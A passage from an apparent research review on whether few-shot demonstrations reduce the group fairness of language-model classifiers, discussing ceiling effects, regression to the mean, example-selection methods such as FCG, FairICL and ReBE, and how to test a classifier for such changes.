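| Same group | 84.5 / 85.0 | 85.1 / 95.6 | 58.9 / 93.3 | 69.6 / 96.9 | 69.8 / 98.8 | 62.3 / 95.7 |
| Mixed groups | 84.5 / 84.4 | 84.9 / 95.4 | 61.6 / 81.5 | 69.6 / 93.6 | 69.8 / 98.6 | 61.5 / 97.8 |

(Each cell gives macro-F1, then 1-GAP. "Same group" demonstrations all come from the test item's demographic group.)

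Demonstrations lowered 1-GAP in 23 of the 30 comparisons, so the warning about fairness mostly holds. The claim that demonstrations do not help is weaker, because macro-F1 rose in 16 of the 30. Both scores fell with all five strategies for Flan-UL2 on the biographies and for Llama 2 13B-chat on HateXplain, although in one of the HateXplain cases 1-GAP fell by only 0.2 points. On the biographies, Llama 2 13B-chat lost an average of 5 points of fairness but gained 20 points of macro-F1, a trade that many users would accept. On the tweets, the same model became fairer with every strategy.

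The count also depends on the cutoff. On the biographies, gpt-3.5-turbo falls just short of the fairness cutoff, with a macro-F1 of 84.6 and a 1-GAP of 87.4. All five strategies raised its 1-GAP, and similar examples raised its macro-F1 to 86.7 and its 1-GAP to 92.4. Lowering the fairness cutoff to 85 adds this case and two others, and fairness then falls in 64% of comparisons instead of 77%.

Flan-UL2 responded to examples in opposite ways on two datasets. On HateXplain it started with a macro-F1 of 60.9 and a 1-GAP of only 71.0, and every strategy raised macro-F1 above 68 and 1-GAP above 82. Two statistical effects can produce the same pattern even if examples do nothing to fairness, so the pattern alone doesn't show that examples help unfair classifiers and harm fair ones.

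### A score that can only fall

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90 of 100 male physicians and 90 of 100 female physicians, so its 1-GAP score is 100. Its answers vary slightly between runs, and on the next run it identifies two more men or two fewer. Either change lowers its score to 98. A second classifier identifies 85 of the men and 95 of the women, and scores 90. The same variation changes its score to 92 or 88, which average 90. Random variation can therefore only lower a perfect score, which is a ceiling effect, while the second classifier's score stays the same on average.

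Flan-UL2's results on the tweets look like an example of this. A classifier with a true recall of 70% for both dialects would have an average 1-GAP between 98 and 99, because of sampling noise in groups of 2,000 tweets. Flan-UL2 scored 99.6 without demonstrations, which is better than a perfectly fair classifier would usually score. Four of the five strategies lowered its score to between 98.6 and 99.1, which is still as good as we would expect from a perfectly fair classifier.

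The realistic ceiling is lower when groups are small. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, used simulations to show that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups overstates the true disparity, because noise raises some groups' measured performance and lowers others'. They also trained a conventional classifier on the Adult dataset. The classifier's recall seemed to differ clearly between races and between age groups, but after correcting for noise, they could no longer rule out equal recall.

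On HateXplain, the two smallest racial groups may have only about 35 and 15 non-toxic posts. If a classifier has a 60% chance of recognising a non-toxic post, whatever the race, chance alone produces an average gap of 12 points between those two groups, and including the other groups can only widen it. Assuming that 1-GAP covers both labels, this perfectly fair classifier would average at most 88. Llama 2 13B-chat's zero-shot score was higher, at 93.5, probably partly because of luck.

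### High scores that fall by themselves

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to the average when repeated. Suppose that ten classifiers all have a true 1-GAP of 90, and that each test result is four points too high or four points too low with equal probability. About five classifiers will score 94. If a researcher retests those, they will average about 90, because the new errors are again equally likely to be high or low. They will seem to have lost about four points even though none of them has changed, and the classifiers that scored 86 will seem to gain about four points if they are retested too.

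The same thing happens with real measurements. *Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) describes 185 students who each had their pulse measured by two other students. The average was about 73 beats per minute both times, but students whose first reading was near 60 averaged 66.2 on the second. Language models can produce the same effect. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, a second model graded the same 100 replies four times. It judged 57 of them usable on one pass and 46, 49 and 52 on the others, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness. If the pass with 57 had been the baseline, the other three would have shown an average drop of eight usable replies, even though the replies had not changed.

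The fairness scores show a similar pattern. The next table includes all twelve combinations with a zero-shot macro-F1 above 60, and averages 1-GAP over the five strategies:

| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot 1-GAP | Average with demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | davinci-003 | 79.2 | 81.2 | +2.0 |
| Biographies | Llama 2 70B-chat | 85.4 | 90.0 | +4.6 |
| Biographies | gpt-3.5-turbo | 87.4 | 89.8 | +2.4 |
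| Biographies | Flan-UL2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | −7.9 |
| Biographies | Llama 2 13B-chat | 98.4 | 93.3 | −5.1 |
| HateXplain | Flan-UL2 | 71.0 | 83.6 | +12.6 |
| HateXplain | davinci-003 | 84.7 | 76.7 | −8.0 |
| HateXplain | gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.6 | 79.2 | −6.4 |
| HateXplain | Llama 2 13B-chat | 93.5 | 72.1 | −21.4 |
| Tweets | Llama 2 13B-chat | 92.1 | 96.7 | +4.6 |
| Tweets | davinci-003 | 97.5 | 94.0 | −3.5 |
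| Tweets | Flan-UL2 | 99.6 | 99.0 | −0.6 |

(The average for Llama 2 70B-chat omits similar examples, with which its macro-F1 collapsed to 1.0.)

On every dataset, adding demonstrations raised the lowest zero-shot score and lowered the highest. Regression to the mean alone would leave the overall average about the same, as it roughly was on the biographies (88.6 without demonstrations, 87.8 with them) and the tweets (96.4 and 96.6). On HateXplain, the average fell from 83.7 to 77.9, so something else may have contributed.

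### How much of each drop is luck?

The size of the effect depends on how much of the difference between the first scores is noise. *Regression to the mean* (2005) points out that it is stronger when measurements contain more error. If $\mu$ is the average score, $x_1$ a classifier's first score, and $r$ the share of the variance in first scores that reflects real differences, the expected second score is

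$$E[x_2 \mid x_1] = \mu + r\,(x_1 - \mu)$$

On the biographies, the noise in a gap has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, while the five zero-shot scores have a standard deviation of 7.3, so $r$ is about 0.9. The expected second score for Flan-UL2 is $88.6 + 0.9 \times 4.2 \approx 92.4$, which is 0.4 points below its zero-shot score. Its actual average with demonstrations was 7.9 points below, so sampling noise explains very little of the change.

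All five drops are measured against the same zero-shot score, so if that score had been high by chance, every strategy would have looked harmful. But a side experiment by Aguirre and colleagues, in which the prompt also stated each person's gender, provides a second baseline. Flan-UL2's zero-shot 1-GAP there was 92.0, close to the original 92.8, and demonstrations lowered it to between 80.6 and 89.6. Macro-F1 again fell under all five strategies. This is good evidence that demonstrations made Flan-UL2 less fair on this task.

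The evidence from HateXplain is much weaker. With groups of 35 and 15 posts, noise gives the gap a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is as large as the spread between the four models' zero-shot scores. In the worst case, $r$ is close to zero, and we would expect Llama 2 13B-chat to fall from 93.5 to about 84 in a repeat test without demonstrations, which is almost half of its average drop. The effect of regression is probably smaller, because both prompts used the same posts and so some of the same noise affects both scores.

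Flan-UL2's improvement on HateXplain may also be partly regression. When the prompt stated the race that a post was about, the model's zero-shot 1-GAP rose from 71.0 to 82.2. Demonstrations added an average of 6.4 points to this higher baseline, about half of the original gain. However, the changed prompt also lowered zero-shot macro-F1 from 60.9 to 49.7, so the two baselines are not equivalent.

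### Records that differ only in race or sex

A ceiling effect is easiest to see in tests of individual fairness. In their 2026 revision, Chhikara and colleagues gave three models pairs of records from Adult, COMPAS and the law school data. The second record in each pair was a copy of the first, with the person's sex or race switched in one test and left out in the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gave both records the same label.

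The few-shot prompts contained two examples, the training record most similar to the first record in the pair and a copy altered in the same way. All the prompts in the next table included an instruction to treat matching records alike:

| Model | Change to the copy | Adult | COMPAS | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Attribute switched | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| mistral-small | Attribute switched | 0.975 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
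| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attribute switched | 1.0 → 0.925 | 1.0 → 0.995 | 1.0 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Attribute removed | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.995 |
| mistral-small | Attribute removed | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.983 → 0.995 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attribute removed | 0.984 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.85 | 0.975 → 0.925 |

(Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.)

Fourteen of the 18 zero-shot scores were already 1.0, the maximum, so examples could not raise them. With examples, nine of these stayed at 1.0 and five fell. Three of the other four scores rose. The average fell from 0.997 to 0.952 in the first test and from 0.994 to 0.974 in the second, although Chhikara and colleagues describe the effect of examples in the first test as a small further improvement.

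Neither a ceiling effect nor regression to the mean can explain Claude's drop from 1.0 to 0.65. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.005, which suggests about 200 pairs of records per test. If so, Claude labeled the two records differently in no pairs without examples and in about 70 pairs with them. If the true rate of differing labels had been even 2% under both prompts, 70 out of 200 would have been practically impossible. A single unlucky example cannot explain the drop either, because the program retrieved a new one for each pair.

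Chhikara and colleagues do not explain why examples had this effect. When they asked Claude to check its answers against the fairness rule and revise them if necessary, its score returned to 1.0, so it could apply the rule. The other two models did not have this problem with the same kind of examples.

The near-perfect zero-shot scores are less impressive than they look, because the model saw both records together and only had to detect that they matched. A real applicant's record would not come paired with a copy that differs only in sex. Without the instruction to treat matching records alike, the average zero-shot score for switched attributes was 0.62 on Adult, 0.71 on COMPAS and 0.86 on the law school data, which left plenty of room for improvement.

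### The repeat tests that are mostly missing

The most useful addition would be a second zero-shot run. Bland recommends using one baseline measurement to select the cases and another to measure the change. Researchers could select the classifiers that look accurate and fair in the first run, then compare their few-shot results with the second run, so that luck in the first run isn't mistaken for harm from few-shot prompting. Repeating the few-shot prompt with new demonstrations would show whether the loss depends on which demonstrations were chosen. Reporting which group has the higher recall would help reveal ceiling effects, since a signed gap can move in either direction from zero.

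*Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale*, a reanalysis of asthma drug trials, shows how informative a repeat measurement can be. The drug seemed to help most in people whose lungs had reacted worst to exercise after a placebo, with a slope of −0.69. In four of the trials, 45 people had taken the placebo test twice, and comparing their two results gave a slope of only −0.15. Regression to the mean therefore explained a small part of the pattern. For the five models on the biographies, the slope between zero-shot 1-GAP and its change is −0.56, while the estimated noise alone would produce about −0.10. But this is a calculation from five models, and a second run would be better evidence.

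Repeating a run is also worthwhile with current models. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) repeated a run on engineering problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed problems in the first run and eight in the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. If most of the changes in a small demographic group went the same way, they could open or close a large gap between groups.

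Among studies that compare zero-shot and few-shot fairness, the one by Guo and colleagues comes closest to having the data needed to answer this question, because it ran both kinds of prompt with many seeds. They did not choose models for their good initial scores, so regression to the mean should hardly affect their averages. On average, adding demonstrations did little or nothing to worsen the widest gaps. But OPT-6.7B, the only model with published recall for each emotion, averaged about 72% without demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence about classifiers that start out both accurate and fair.

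One of their charts also leaves the baseline unclear. It plots individual few-shot runs of OPT-13B against a line for zero-shot bias. The line is the mean of the zero-shot runs according to the caption, but their maximum according to the text. If it is the mean, many zero-shot runs would also lie above it, so few-shot runs above the line would not show that examples amplified bias.

Other cases in which good zero-shot results worsened with examples have the same weakness as those in Aguirre and colleagues' study, because a model that stands out for a good first score is also the one most likely to do worse in a repeat test, even without examples. Llama 3 70B, the least biased model in the pronoun tests, became slightly more biased with examples. In *FLEX* (2025), a benchmark that uses adversarial prompts to provoke biased answers, Llama 2 13B was remarkably resistant without examples but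 much less so with them, even when the examples showed unbiased answers. The paper suggests that examples make the model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones, which is plausible.

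## Can a better choice of examples prevent the harm?

A better choice of examples can prevent some of the harm, but no selection strategy has reliably made few-shot prompts fairer than zero-shot prompts for classifying text. On tabular records, several methods produce much smaller fairness gaps than zero-shot prompts, although randomly chosen examples often provide part of this reduction too. Some of these methods require the sex or race of each person being classified, which a user may not know or may not be allowed to use.

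### Five ways to pick ten examples

Aguirre and colleagues compared five selection strategies, each with ten demonstrations:

- Random demonstrations can come from anywhere in the training data.
- Similar demonstrations are the ten training texts closest to the one being classified. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the program picks the vectors with the smallest cosine distance.
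- Diverse demonstrations come from sorting the same vectors into ten clusters and taking the text nearest the centre of each. Every test item gets the same ten.
- Same-group demonstrations are a random draw from the demographic group of the person being classified.
- Mixed-group demonstrations are one fixed set that represents the groups, such as five men and five women.

The published averages again include many models that failed the task. The next table covers only the models that beat chance under all six prompts. For the biographies and HateXplain, these are davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo, Flan-UL2 and Llama 2 13B-chat, and for the tweets they are the same models except gpt-3.5-turbo.

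| Demonstrations | Biographies | HateXplain | Tweets | Fairer than zero-shot | Fairer than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 79.8 / 89.5 | 62.4 / 83.7 | 64.2 / 96.4 | – | 8 of 11 |
| Random | 83.4 / 86.1 | 66.9 / 77.4 | 66.6 / 96.8 | 3 of 11 | – |
| Similar | 85.2 / 88.4 | 66.9 / 75.7 | 68.1 / 98.2 | 6 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Diverse | 81.8 / 86.3 | 65.4 / 70.8 | 67.2 / 94.0 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
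| Same group | 83.4 / 88.4 | 65.2 / 85.1 | 67.2 / 97.1 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Mixed groups | 83.4 / 87.4 | 66.9 / 80.6 | 67.0 / 96.7 | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

(The dataset columns give mean macro-F1, then mean 1-GAP. The last two columns count the combinations of model and dataset in which 1-GAP was higher.)

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that similar examples offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and the table partly supports this. Similar examples had the highest macro-F1 on the biographies and the tweets, and they beat the zero-shot prompt on fairness slightly more often than not. On HateXplain, however, they were 8 points less fair than the zero-shot prompt. Similar examples can also fail suddenly, as they did with Llama 2 70B-chat on the biographies.

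*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) notes that when one label is much more common than the others, all the retrieved examples may have that label, and the model may repeat it regardless of the text. This may matter for HateXplain, where roughly 80% of the posts seem to count as toxic. Even ten random posts would all be toxic about 11% of the time. A harmless post that mentions a racial group may resemble toxic posts about that group, and the retrieved examples would then be toxic. If this happened more often for some groups than for others, it would widen the gap, but nobody has checked the retrieved posts.

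Results with other models and tasks are no more consistent. In the emotion experiments by Guo and colleagues, using similar examples instead of random ones lowered OPT-6.7B's widest recall gap from an average of 0.18 to 0.12, but raised OPT-13B's from 0.17 to 0.21. For medical images, *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) also found that random, similarity-based and clustering-based selection gave inconsistent fairness. It proposes a method that balances the demographic groups and then picks similar cases.

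### When each group gets its own prompt

Aguirre and colleagues describe same-group examples as the least successful strategy, but much of the evidence for this comes from models that failed the task. Same-group examples had their worst average on the tweets, where more than half of the gap between them and random examples came from UL2 and Llama 2 13B, which both scored below chance. Among the competent models, same-group examples were fairer than random ones in 8 of 11 cases. They also averaged 1.4 points higher than zero-shot prompts on HateXplain, though the noise on that dataset is far larger than this difference.

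The same-group strategy still carries a particular risk, which is clearest in a follow-up test. The researchers combined same-group and diverse selection for six open models, presumably giving each group its own fixed set of ten diverse examples. Compared with ordinary same-group examples, the combination raised LLaMA 65B's 1-GAP from 85.2 to 96.6 on the biographies but lowered it from 92.5 to 73.0 on the tweets. Macro-F1 rose on both datasets.

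UL2's results on the tweets suggest why. With one diverse set of examples for both dialects, it had a macro-F1 of 33.5 and a 1-GAP of 100, almost exactly what it would score by always giving the same answer. With a separate diverse set for each dialect, its macro-F1 was 50.6 and its 1-GAP was 2.4. A model that called every tweet in one dialect happy and every tweet in the other sad would score 50 and 0. UL2 therefore probably still ignored the tweets, but the two prompts pushed it towards different answers. Any prompt can bias a model towards one label, and giving each group its own prompt can turn that bias into a gap between groups.

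Despite these results, Aguirre and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using either diverse examples from the person's own group or similar examples from all groups. The second option does not fully avoid group-specific prompts, because about 80% of the similar examples came from the same group as the person.

Given that overlap, restricting similar examples to the person's own group should have changed only about two in ten of them, but it reduced Flan-UL2's macro-F1 on the biographies from 85.3 to 31.9 and LLaMA 65B's from 74.1 to 8.6. A problem with the output format or the code seems a more likely cause than such a small change in the examples, although the paper does not report the outputs.

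Stating the demographic group in the prompt did not reliably help either. On HateXplain, it raised Flan-UL2's 1-GAP by 3 to 7 points under all five strategies but lowered its macro-F1 by 1 to 4 points. For LLaMA 65B, it raised macro-F1 under all five strategies but lowered 1-GAP by 8 to 26 points.

### Favouring the disadvantaged group

Researchers working with tabular data have tried showing the model more examples of people from the group it disadvantages. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* tested this using eight demonstrations per prompt and 512 test records, split equally between men and women and between the labels. The next table shows GPT-3.5's results for predicting income on Adult. The last two rows use a search method described below.

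| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68.6 | 22.3 | 32.0 |
| Men and women, both labels | 73.1 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Women only, both labels | 73.3 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Women only, one label | 72.3 | 15.6 | 19.1 |
| Men and women, both labels, chosen by search | 73.4 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Women only, both labels, chosen by search | 77.9 | 6.6 | 10.9 |

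All of these prompts beat the zero-shot prompt on both accuracy and fairness. But without the search, most of the gain came from adding any balanced examples, and using only examples of women narrowed the parity gap by one more point. The published standard errors make that one-point difference look more certain than it is, because they divide the standard deviation across five draws by 5 instead of by the square root of 5. With the correct formula, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors.

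The researchers then changed the stated sex or income in the examples to find out which one mattered. Each test started from a single set of eight people with equal numbers of high and low earners:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.8 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| The same women, labelled as men | 76.2 | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| Men | 71.5 | 20.3 | 25.8 |
| The same men, labelled as women | 70.9 | 16.8 | 21.1 |

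Labelling the women in the examples as men removed the whole improvement in the parity gap over the zero-shot prompt. The occupations, incomes and working hours stayed the same, so the word for the person's sex must have caused the change. This is good evidence that examples of women made GPT-3.5 fairer to women on this task, although it comes from only one set of women and one set of men.

Giving every example the same income label generally made the results worse. The parity gap did shrink in one version, from 20.3 to 16.0 points, when all the male examples had the same label. But the smaller gap is misleading, because the model predicted a high income for far fewer people of either sex, and the rate for women fell from 51% of the rate for men to 43%. The paper does not make clear which income label these examples had, because it defines its label notation in two opposite ways.

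Examples of women did not help every model, and the models whose gaps shrank most had started with the largest gaps. With four examples, Claude 3 Haiku's parity gap on Adult fell from 23 points with no examples to 16 with women only. Claude 3 Sonnet's gap grew from 6 points with no examples to 11 with a mixture of men and women and 14 with women only, while its accuracy rose from 66% to as much as 75%. On a dataset of credit card customers, GPT-4 Turbo's equalized odds gap fell from 31 points to between 9 and 13, but davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 both had larger gaps under all three strategies than with no examples.

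### Searching for a good set

The search method in the earlier table is FCG, short for Fairness via Clustering-Genetic. It first divides the training data into four subgroups, one for each combination of sex and income. It sorts each subgroup into eight clusters and keeps the five people nearest the centre of each, which leaves 160 candidates. In each round, it draws a few candidates, uses them as demonstrations for 60 validation records, and scores the result:

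$$\text{score} = \alpha \max(\Delta F,\, p) + (1-\alpha)\max(\Delta R,\, p)$$

$\Delta F$ is the gain in F1 over the zero-shot prompt, and $\Delta R$ is the gain in an equalized odds ratio, which is 1 when the error rates are equal. The study set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $p$ to 0.05. Candidates from high-scoring draws are more likely to appear in later draws, which makes the method "genetic". After ten rounds, the candidates with the best average scores go into the prompt.

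When all the examples were women, FCG reduced the parity gap to 6.6 points, compared with 15.8 for randomly chosen women and 22.3 for no examples. Replacing half of FCG's choices with random women gave a gap of about 12 points, so the scoring seems to have contributed. However, the validation set is very small. With balanced data, it has 15 people per subgroup, so one wrong answer changes an error rate by almost 7 points. The floor $p$ also gives a set that makes the model much less fair the same fairness score as one that changes nothing, so the search cannot detect that harm.

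The balanced test set may exaggerate these results. Li and colleagues retested eight prompting methods, including FCG, with GPT-4o-mini, and the methods' fairness results were 36% to 138% better on balanced test sets than on natural ones. Fine-tuning the language model on all the training data helped more than demonstrations did, but it did not significantly improve fairness over conventional bias-reduction methods.

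*Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (Bhaila, Van and colleagues, 2024) introduces another method for choosing examples, called FairICL. It first creates artificial records in which sex has no connection to the label. For each record, it draws a label at random, fills in job, education and other attributes from real people with that label, and adds a random sex. A small language model then learns the task from the artificial and real records together. Training changes only the vectors of a few new tokens, $\hat{\theta}$, placed at the start of the prompt. FairICL then ranks each real record $(x_i, y_i)$ by $P(\hat{\theta} \mid x_i, y_i)$, the probability that the small model would produce those tokens after reading the record, and takes demonstrations for a larger model from the top of the ranking.

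The idea behind FairICL is that records typical of the task, as learned from the less biased data, will make good demonstrations. On Adult, FairICL reduced Llama 2 13B's parity gap from 14 to 8 points and its recall gap from 11 to 3, with almost no change in accuracy. These figures come from *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025), which includes them for comparison. The baseline seems to be random examples, so the figures do not show whether FairICL also beats a zero-shot prompt.

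### Chosen examples or a better instruction

Changing the instruction may work as well as choosing examples. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* compared four ways to equalise positive predictions for men and women:

- For few-shot selection, the program retrieved similar people of the same sex and tried 36 combinations of the shares of positive labels shown for men and for women.
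- For prompt optimisation, a language model wrote a fairness instruction, saw the accuracy and parity of earlier attempts, and tried again, for 100 rounds.
- Soft prompt tuning trained 50 vectors at the start of the prompt, with a penalty for unequal positive predictions. The model's own weights stayed fixed.
- For self-refinement, the model classified 40 people at once, compared the rates for men and women, and changed some of its borderline answers if the rates differed by more than 15 points.

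Mistral 7B shows how the first three methods compare on Adult, German Credit and two newer sets of census records from New York, one about public health insurance and one about income:

| Method | Adult | German Credit | Health insurance | New York income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83 / 0.36 / 0.43 | 62 / 0.82 / 0.73 | 67 / 0.49 / 0.26 | 76 / 0.86 / 0.89 |
| Chosen examples | 80 / 0.93 / 0.68 | 57 / 0.95 / 0.92 | 66 / 0.93 / 0.83 | 76 / 0.99 / 0.59 |
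| Optimised instruction | 81 / 0.55 / 0.77 | 70 / 0.90 / 0.68 | 66 / 0.94 / 0.88 | 71 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Soft prompt | 75 / 0.90 / 0.62 | 65 / 0.97 / 0.90 | 56 / 0.92 / 0.88 | 75 / 0.85 / 0.91 |

(Each cell gives accuracy in percent, the parity ratio and the equalized odds ratio. Ratios compare the lower rate with the higher one, so 1 means equal.)

Across three models and four datasets, choosing the examples raised the average parity ratio from 0.72 to 0.94 and hardly changed average accuracy. Optimised instructions raised the ratio to 0.91 and improved accuracy by one or two points. Soft prompts lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8 points on Adult and 11 on health insurance. Self-refinement was tested on larger models. On Adult, it raised Claude Sonnet's parity ratio from 0.50 to 0.98 but lowered its accuracy from 79% to 73%. On health insurance, it made parity worse for both models tested.

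These results improve on zero-shot prompts, but the reported figures probably overstate parity. The researchers had only 50 labelled validation records, so they used those to measure accuracy and measured parity on the test set. They reported a version with a parity ratio of at least 0.9 whenever one was available. If a test set contains 330 women and 670 men and the model gives 20% of each group the positive label, sampling error alone shifts the ratio by more than 0.1. Picking from many versions therefore favours those whose ratios were high by chance on this test set, and the same prompts would probably produce less equal results for new people.

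Improving parity can also make error rates less equal between groups. On New York income data, chosen examples raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99, but its equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. The method does not use true outcomes and is designed only to equalize overall rates. Similarly, Chhikara and colleagues changed some true labels so that the groups had equal shares of positive examples. Some of the optimised instructions were even more direct, such as one to approve women with unskilled or skilled jobs at a rate at least 10% higher than men with the same job types.

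### A learned prefix

Guo and colleagues keep the examples and add a learned prefix, called ReBE, that is meant to cancel the bias. The prefix consists of a few trainable vectors in front of the prompt, as in soft prompt tuning. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, $\alpha L_{\text{acc}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{bias}}$. The first is the ordinary loss for predicting the right emotion. The second is

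$$L_{\text{bias}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's internal vector for sentence $i$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the vectors. $P(i)$ contains sentences with the same emotion but a different demographic group, and $A(i)$ contains sentences with a different emotion but the same group. The loss is therefore lower when the vector for a sentence about a sad man is close to those for sad women and far from those for frightened men. This targets OPT-6.7B's error of labelling sad men "fear".

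With random examples, ReBE reduced OPT-6.7B's widest recall gap in the worst run from 0.47 to 0.32, but average accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. Using a determinantal point process to choose relevant and varied examples instead, without ReBE, reduced the gap more, to 0.27, and raised accuracy to 87%. Adding ReBE to those examples reduced the gap only slightly further, to 0.25.

An experiment with GPT-J helps to separate the two losses:

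| Training | Accuracy | Widest recall gap, average | Widest recall gap, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 84% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy loss only | 86% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Bias loss only | 26% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Both (ReBE) | 84% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Using the bias loss alone produced the smallest gaps, but its accuracy was 26%, close to random guessing among four emotions. The full method improved the worst run but on average was no better than training for accuracy alone. Small test samples probably produced much of the average gap in these experiments, so there may have been little real bias for ReBE to remove.

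The main comparisons are between few-shot prompts with and without the prefix, so they do not show whether few-shot prompting with ReBE is fairer than zero-shot prompting.

### Models built for tables

Selecting examples has also improved fairness in tabular foundation models, which learn from large numbers of artificial or real tables instead of text. Kenfack and colleagues tested three of them, TabPFNv2, TabICL and TabDPT. These models take the numbers in a table directly, and their "prompt" can be an entire training set, with up to 10,000 rows for TabPFNv2 and 500,000 for TabICL. They have no zero-shot mode for comparison, because without labelled rows they have no information about the task. They also have not learned from text what people say about women or minorities, so any bias must come mainly from the rows they receive.

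Giving both groups equal numbers of rows barely improved fairness. The most successful method was to keep only rows from which it is hard to guess a person's group. Kenfack and colleagues set aside 20% of the data and trained a classifier on it to predict sex or race. For each remaining row, they used conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible answers guaranteed to include the true one with a chosen probability, here 95%. They kept the row if the set contained both groups.

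On Adult, this method reduced TabPFN's parity gap from 17.0 to 5.5 points and its recall gap from 8.8 to 3.9, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%. The method leaves fewer rows for the model to learn from, which explains much of the lost accuracy. Having fewer rows does not explain the smaller gaps, because the method had the smallest gaps at every number of rows tested. Kenfack and colleagues compare this result with FCG's 77.9% accuracy and 6.6-point gap, but the FCG figures come from a balanced test set, so the two results are not directly comparable.

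An older technique, the correlation remover, raised the parity gap on census income data from 0.14 to 0.26. It adjusts every column to remove its correlation with the protected attribute. The adjustment depends on a person's group, and the model could detect this. TabPFN could predict the protected attribute correctly for 77% of people before the adjustment and 100% after it. When the researchers adjusted only the labelled rows and left the test rows unchanged, the share fell to 54% and fairness improved.

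A newer approach removes the need to select rows. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds group fairness into the model's initial training, so the model can make fairer predictions from ordinary labelled rows in a single pass. The resulting models improved demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds on 120 census tasks and 12 others, with competitive accuracy.

### Which methods need to know a person's group

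The methods differ in how much they need to know about the people involved:

| Method | Group labels in the training data | Group of each person classified | Access to model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar or diverse examples | No | No | No |
| Mixed-group or women-only examples | Yes | No | No |
| FCG | Yes | No | No |
| FairICL | Yes | No | Of a small model |
| ReBE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncertain rows (tabular models) | For part of the data | No | No |
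| Same-group examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same-sex neighbours with adjusted labels | Yes | Yes | No |

(The middle column shows whether the method needs a person's group to build that person's prompt.)

The methods in the last two rows are hard to use on biographies or tweets from strangers, because someone would first have to guess each author's sex or race. They also conflict with individual fairness, because two applicants who differ only in sex get different examples and may therefore get different decisions. Giving everyone the same examples avoids this problem, even if choosing them required group labels.

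Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier, which guesses missing labels for sex or race, could be unlawful in some countries. They use it only to measure how uncertain its guesses are, and warn against using it for anything except measuring or reducing bias.

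## How can one tell whether examples have made a particular classifier less fair?

A user can test this by running the zero-shot and few-shot prompts on the same items, with several sets of examples, and checking whether the gap between groups changes by more than chance would explain. Each item's correct label and demographic group must be known, even if neither prompt mentions the group. With 500 people per group for each label, a user can usually detect a five-point change in the gap, but not a change of one or two points.

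### A test on the same items

For a recruiter who sorts biographies, the test has five steps:

1. Set the test biographies aside before choosing any examples, and decide how large a change in the gap would matter.
2. Run the zero-shot prompt twice, then run about ten random sets of examples, each in at least two orders. Keep the instruction, the list of options and the scoring program the same throughout.
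3. Count the answers that match no label, and compare macro-F1 with random guessing and with a constant answer. If a prompt fails this check, ignore its fairness score.
4. For each occupation, write down recall for men and for women separately, with the number of people behind each figure.
5. For each biography, note whether the examples turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right one into a wrong one, and compare the average change for men with that for women.

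The second zero-shot run shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and it guards against regression to the mean. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible.

Someone who will use a single fixed prompt should test that prompt on as many people as possible. Testing the ten sets of examples shows whether examples tend to make this classifier less fair, and gives some idea of how unfair an unlucky set could make it.

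### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose that a classifier recognises 85% of physicians, and that the test includes 500 men and 500 women who are physicians. The standard error of the difference in recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} \approx 0.0226$$

or about 2.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 4.4 points. An observed gap of three points is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere between about −1.4 and 7.4.

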